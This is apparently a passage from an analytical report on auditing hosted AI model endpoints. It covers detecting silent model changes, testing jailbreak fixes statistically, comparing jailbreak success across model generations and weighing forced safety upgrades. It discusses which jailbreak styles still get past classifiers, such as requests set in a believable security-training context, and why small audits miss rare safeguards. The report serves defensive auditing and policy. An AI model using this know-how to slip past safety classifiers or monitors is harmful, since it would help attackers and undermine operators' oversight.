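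### Watching one endpoint over time

The insurer can check whether a pinned copy has changed by comparing the endpoint's current answers with its past ones, which requires no second copy. This takes fewer queries with APIs that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its most likely next tokens. These contain far more information than the chosen token alone.

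Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints a single letter, "x", and asked for one token in return. They averaged each token's log probability over one set of responses, did the same for a later set, and measured the average gap between them:

S = average over all tokens of |earlier mean log probability − later mean log probability|

A test based on random splits, like the one in Model Equality Testing, then shows whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Using it to monitor one endpoint hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

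Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. None were on the 19 endpoints they tracked at OpenAI, and two were on the four at Azure, including one on gpt-4o. New chips or new serving software could have caused the Azure changes, and the method can't distinguish these from new weights, so the result doesn't prove that Microsoft broke its promise to keep the weights fixed. Four endpoints are also too few for a fair comparison between the two companies. The team asked some of the other hosts about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't answer.

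Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the output. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two, and even a tiny change to the model can make it choose one consistently. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, so the tester doesn't have to search for new prompts after each change, and accumulates evidence over time.

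### What the tests miss

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | A trusted copy for comparison | Changes that affect few answers |
| Tool choices | A trusted copy of a model that uses tools | New instructions that leave tool choices alone |
| One-word answers | Profiles of known models | Models without a profile, and small changes to a known one |
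| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | Changes that leave the first token alone |
| Near-tied prompts | Prompts on which the model wavers | Changes that leave the first token alone |

All five methods are likely to miss a safety classifier that acts only on rare requests. A classifier that blocks requests for exploit code would not block test prompts such as "x" or "Name a smell", so the audit's answers would look the same before and after an update. If the classifier blocked one ordinary request in 10,000, an audit of 250 requests would have a 2.5% chance of including at least one blocked request, and one unusual answer would hardly affect the statistics.

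An audit can also miss rare serving faults. At the peak rate of Bedrock's routing fault in 2025, an audit of 250 independent requests would have had a 64% chance of containing no misrouted request. *API-TAIL* (2026) studied hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Rival tests that, like its own, allowed for a host's legitimate settings could not detect such a model when it answered 10% of 200 requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of diverted requests directly, but it uses requests for random numbers and other sequences, which would not trigger a classifier either.

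A tester can choose prompts that are more likely to trigger the safeguards. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared resellers with official APIs partly on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a host, because it covers only the answers sampled.

A safer way to look for a classifier update is to resend harmless questions that the old classifier blocked, since this requires no dangerous requests. Suppose a company had kept a list of 50 harmless biology questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked in July 2026. After the August update, most of them should have gone through. If Anthropic's API answered 40 of them and Bedrock still blocked all 50, Bedrock was probably running the old classifier. If both answered about 40, Bedrock probably had the update or something similar. This test only works if the company saved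 the blocked questions before the update.

### Testing a fix

Suppose a developer announces that it has blocked a jailbreak, and a tester wants to check the fix on Bedrock. The tester sends n independent prompts that use the jailbreak, and none gets through. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

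(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Prompts, with none getting through | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A tester needs 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%, roughly the standard Anthropic claimed for Fable 5's new classifier. If one of the 300 gets through, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and the tester needs about 475 trials in total, with no other failures, to bring it back down to 1%.

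A 1% failure rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate matters less if the host notices the first few attempts and closes the account.

Checking whether a hosted copy has the fix at all takes far fewer trials. If the jailbreak used to work half the time, five attempts in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time on an unprotected copy. The tester needs to know that earlier success rate, because otherwise the failures might mean only that the prompts never worked, or that the model's training had always made it refuse them.

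The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Testing 300 rewordings of one trick gives little evidence about a different trick, and sending the same prompt 300 times tests only that prompt. The trials must also be independent. With sticky routing, all 300 requests from one account might reach servers that already had the fix while other customers' requests went to servers without it. A careful tester would spread the trials over several accounts, regions and days, and would repeat them after any update.

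The host's rules may prevent such a test. An abuse-detection system cannot distinguish an auditor's three hundred attempts to get exploit code from an attacker's. If AWS suspended the insurer's account over the test, the claims assistant could stop working. Anthropic accepts reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through its HackerOne programme, but permission from Anthropic would not necessarily protect a tester's account with AWS. Testers who find a gap also have to keep the working prompt secret until the host closes the gap, so other customers can't easily check the result.

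Operators could offer stronger evidence of what they are running. Researchers have worked on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer, but Chauvin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a proof took several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* proposes trusted execution instead, according to Parikh. This uses secure hardware that can provide evidence of which software it is running. To show whether the safeguards include a fix, AWS would need to make the hardware check the classifier as well as the weights, and the developer would need to publish which classifier version contains the fix.

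## Whether safety fixes should override a pinned version

An insurer that pins a model version gets stable answers, but some of the risk may fall on people who never agreed to it. The argument for letting an operator override the pin runs as follows:

1. The pinned version has a known, serious flaw.
2. A fix exists.
3. Many customers will not move in time.
4. The harm falls on people outside the contract between the customer and the operator.
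5. The operator should therefore impose the fix.

The operator could put a new safety classifier around the pinned weights, move the customer to new weights or shut the old version down. A classifier is the easiest of these to justify, because the customer keeps the weights it tested. Anthropic already retrains classifiers around pinned models, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early over a security problem.

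### Deciding which flaws are serious

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If every jailbreak justified an override, operators could override every pin at any time, so overrides require a threshold. Setting one is hard because testers disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak.

*JailMeter* (2026) tested eight existing methods of judging jailbreaks on the same human-labelled answers and found accuracies from 29% to 81%. The least accurate method tended to count any cooperative-sounding answer as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful. Mitra (2026) corrected a similar problem in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. The paper's first version counted every non-refusal as a success, which made attacks look two to three times as successful as they were.

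An operator could reduce such errors by acting only when independent testers have reproduced a jailbreak and confirmed that it gives an attacker real help. Anthropic's draft severity scale would screen out many minor cases. Outside confirmation also matters because retiring an old model frees chips, which might make an operator too quick to declare a safety emergency on its own evidence.

### Whether newer versions are safer

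The available fix is often a newer version, which helps only if that version is safer. Models do seem to have become harder to jailbreak over several years. *SoK* (2026) tested models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a significant gap in robustness between earlier and later generations. *JailMeter* tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family.

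Comparisons of successive versions are less encouraging. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts, written by professional red teamers, to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. Mitra used an automated search to develop attacks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

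| Study | Older version | Newer version | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Ford and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Ford and colleagues | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Ford and colleagues | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |
| Mitra | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | 21.3% | 19.0% |
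| Mitra | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | 19.0% | 33.7% |
| Mitra | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% |
| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.72% | 8.19% |

In four of the nine comparisons, attacks succeeded more often on the newer version. The studies used different attacks and definitions of success, so their rates can't be compared with each other, but each study found at least one case where the newer version did worse.

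Whether an upgrade improves safety can depend on the product. In Ford and colleagues' appendix, GPT-5 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to prompts with images (27% against 9%) but slightly less vulnerable to text alone (26% against 30%). That upgrade might have made an insurer's assistant safer if it only read text, but less safe if it accepted photographs of damaged cars. The paper's results section gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models, which would make the decline in safety steeper and remove GPT's improvement on text. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer prompts outright, which may explain part of the change.

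In Mitra's tests, attacks succeeded more often in each of the three runs on Gemma 3 than in any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance. Gemma 3 was the first of the four generations to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disturbed its safety training.

Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 shows why an operator should test a replacement for more than the flaw it is meant to fix. When an attacker model kept revising its prompts, requests in the child-safety category succeeded 10.2% of the time on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Fable 5.1. But a single persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. An operator that moved all its users to Fable 5.1 to protect children would have made other kinds of misuse easier.

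The sizes of these changes are uncertain because Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1. In the main comparison, Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the prompts, versus 24% for Fable 5.1. Some of Fable 5's apparent strength came from these missing answers, which might also frustrate ordinary users.

Newer versions are therefore not reliably safer, although a customer still using a model from 2023 would probably gain from upgrading. A new version counts as a fix only if someone has tested it against the particular flaw and checked that it hasn't become much worse elsewhere.

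### Customers who stay put

There is little public data on how many API customers stay on an old version after a safer one appears. Under Azure's default upgrade setting, a customer who does nothing can stay on the less safe version for months.

An operator could warn customers and leave the decision to them. That respects their choice, and some would switch versions quickly, but warnings don't reach everyone, as Azure's GPT-4o upgrade of March 2026 showed.

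Other customers want to upgrade but can't, because the new version hasn't reached their region. Forcing an upgrade wouldn't help them, since the operator has no capacity there to run the new version. The operator could protect people from the old version's copies there only by adding a classifier or shutting them down.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The case for overriding a pinned version is strongest when the victim has no say in which version is used. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write ransomware, the hospital hit by the ransomware can't switch the model to a safer version. The customer that pinned the version may lose nothing, so it has little reason to pay for retesting.

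An override can also hurt outsiders, such as a patient who depends on a medical tool that stops working when its model is removed. The operator has to weigh that harm against the harm of leaving the flaw unfixed, and the balance depends on who can reach the model. An internal tool used by ten trained claims handlers is less likely to be attacked than a public chatbot, which anyone on the internet can try to jailbreak.

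Supporters of overriding pinned versions might add that attackers will look for the weakest copy, so one outdated deployment undermines the fixes everywhere else. This is true only if attackers can reach the old copy, their attacks work on it, and it is capable enough to be useful to them.

Attackers can't easily open an account to reach an old model, because Azure and Bedrock close old models to new customers. Microsoft applies its rule to each Azure subscription separately, so even an existing customer's new subscription doesn't get access. But an attacker doesn't need an account if a company has built a public product on the old model. Anyone who can chat with the insurer's assistant can try to jailbreak it, although the insurer's own filters may block the attempt.

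Attacks often fail to carry over between versions. When Mitra replayed the attacks developed on one Gemma generation against the others, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. A jailbreak found on the newest model may therefore not work on an old one. But a jailbreak first found on the old model already works there, and attackers can search that model for new ones. Two snapshots of the same model may also share more weaknesses than two Gemma generations, which differ in size and design.

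A model's capability matters because attackers have alternatives. Shutting down an old model that may be good enough for some attacks achieves little if many others can do the same work, as Anthropic found with the tasks in Amazon's report. Franco ran the attacks with open models that no longer refused harmful requests. An attacker who can run such a model at home needs a hosted model only for tasks that the open one can't do.

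The most worrying copies are therefore recent, highly capable ones that have just missed a fix. A jailbreak that got past Fable 5's classifiers would give an attacker much more than Claude Sonnet 3 does. None of these studies observed real attackers choosing between versions, so it is plausible but unproven that they seek out the copy with the weakest safeguards.

### The case for leaving validated systems alone

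Suppose a hospital has checked 2,000 answers from one model snapshot and trained its staff to catch that model's usual mistakes. If the operator replaces the weights overnight to fix a jailbreak, the hospital no longer knows how often the system is wrong or what kinds of errors it makes. The new model may be better on average and still make a dangerous mistake that nobody is watching for. The jailbreak, meanwhile, may pose almost no risk in a tool that only doctors can use.

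The replacement may also have faults that its developer missed, as OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update did. Forcing everyone onto one version lets a bad release affect them all at once.

Medical device regulators scrutinize changes to validated systems but don't prohibit them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI-enabled devices that need the US agency's clearance or approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

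The guidance is nonbinding, but it describes the control the FDA expects. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), planned changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and the plan should state whether updates are automatic or manual and how often they may happen. A change outside the plan needs a new submission. If a cloud host replaced the model inside a diagnostic device without warning, the manufacturer could end up supplying a product that neither it nor the FDA had assessed.

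A manufacturer could put some safety updates in its predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan might allow a new classifier, for example, if the device still passes a fixed set of clinical tests. But RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most manufacturers of these devices don't use such plans.

European rules for making medicines may become stricter. A draft from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, covers only models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use large language models in critical production steps. Pinning a model wouldn't make it acceptable, because its answers could still vary.

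The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering that exclusion and held a workshop on it in the summer of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, points out that the workshop did not amend the draft. For the models it does cover, the draft would allow a retrained version only as a controlled change, and a surprise upgrade by a host would not qualify.

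Banks have less specific guidance to rely on. US regulators replaced their rules on model risk in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors, but it excludes generative AI and sets no enforceable requirements. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves. A US bank that pins a language model in order to validate it is therefore following its own policy more than this guidance. That policy can still be sensible, because the bank has to answer for what the model tells its customers.

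Government agencies often have strict approval rules, but agencies on Azure Government already accept changes at about 30 days' notice. Researchers have a stronger claim to a model that never changes, since even a new classifier can change which questions the model answers and spoil comparisons with earlier results. Operators could keep a frozen copy, with its original safeguards, for a small group of approved researchers.

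These arguments are strongest against sudden changes to the weights and weaker against a classifier that blocks only requests for exploit code, which a hospital's tool should never send. But classifiers make mistakes, and a medical customer that remembers Fable 5's original biology classifier has good reason to want a say before the operator installs a new one.

### How far the comparison with software patches goes

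Companies that sell ordinary software face a similar problem. When they publish a patch for a flaw, many customers don't install it, and criminals use the unpatched machines to attack other people. For this reason, many products now install security updates automatically. Microsoft does this with the software that runs its hosted models, which is easy to justify as long as the patches don't change the models' outputs.

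A hosted model is in one way easier to fix than software on millions of private computers. The operator controls every copy on its service, so it can install a change everywhere and reverse it if something goes wrong.

Repairing a model's behaviour is much less exact, however. A programmer can often find the faulty lines, correct them and check that the rest of the program still works, but nobody can identify the few weights that make a model help with ransomware and change only those. Developers instead train the model further, which can alter its answers to unrelated questions. The repair also works only to a degree, as did the classifier that Anthropic built after the June suspension.

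A classifier is more like a firewall rule than a patch, because it blocks known attacks but leaves the underlying fault in place. Franco found that fixed tricks, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on the two models tested. The attacks that still worked put the request in a believable context, such as security training. Simple filters have trouble detecting these attacks because they may be worded just like legitimate requests.

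The comparison therefore supports automatic classifier updates better than automatic model upgrades. Even so, customers need a way to report harmless requests that a classifier update has started to block, and the operator needs to be ready to reverse the update.

### Options short of a forced upgrade

Operators can update the safeguards around a model without changing its weights. *PandaGuard* (2025) tested defences on many models and found that they typically cut the success rate of jailbreaks by a third to a half, with larger gains on the most vulnerable models. Old snapshots could therefore benefit substantially without an upgrade. The study also found that newer models aren't consistently safer, and that Qwen3 models could do worse than the older Qwen2.5, which is another reason not to assume that an upgrade is the right fix.

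To make this acceptable to a hospital or bank, a hosting contract could borrow from the FDA's approach and set out in advance which safeguards the operator may change, which tests each change must pass and how soon the customer will hear about it. The customer would agree to these updates when it signed, and could run its own tests as soon as one arrived. In an emergency, the operator might install the classifier first and let the customer test it afterwards.

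Operators could also give shorter notice for severe flaws. Microsoft's terms for emergency retirements already allow this, but they are too vague for customers to plan around. A better rule would base the notice period on how severe the flaw is and how widely available the model is. For a serious jailbreak, the operator could add a classifier the same day and give customers a month to test a replacement. A customer whose tool is open only to trained staff could apply to keep the old version longer. The operator would shut down the old model immediately only if no classifier works and the model gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

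Forced migration to new weights is the hardest option to defend. It causes the most disruption for customers who have validated a version, and the evidence on successive versions doesn't show that newer ones are generally safer. It makes sense when tests show that the new version fixes a severe flaw that a classifier can't contain.

All of these options depend on the operator learning about the flaw. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, often on a different form.

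The forms also tend to omit details that matter for hosted copies. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version and how the reporter reached it, such as through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A report that lists the model only as "Claude" doesn't help AWS work out whether the flaw affects a snapshot on Bedrock.

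Longpre and colleagues built *FLARE-AI* to address this, following earlier work by Longpre and others in 2025. A reporter answers a few questions, six of them required, and the system produces a standard report that software can read. The reporter can then send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The system doesn't store reports by default, which limits what an attacker could steal from it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related proposal for coordination centres, where organisations would subscribe to reports about particular models. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and AWS to reports about every model it hosts.

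Sharing reports more widely is risky because each additional recipient could leak a working jailbreak, and a slow host's customers would be exposed if the details became public before it installed the fix. Developers and hosts would need to agree not to publish before a set date, as software companies often do. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether their system speeds up repairs, and it doesn't oblige anyone to make them. Their list of consulted organisations includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which would have to install many of the fixes.
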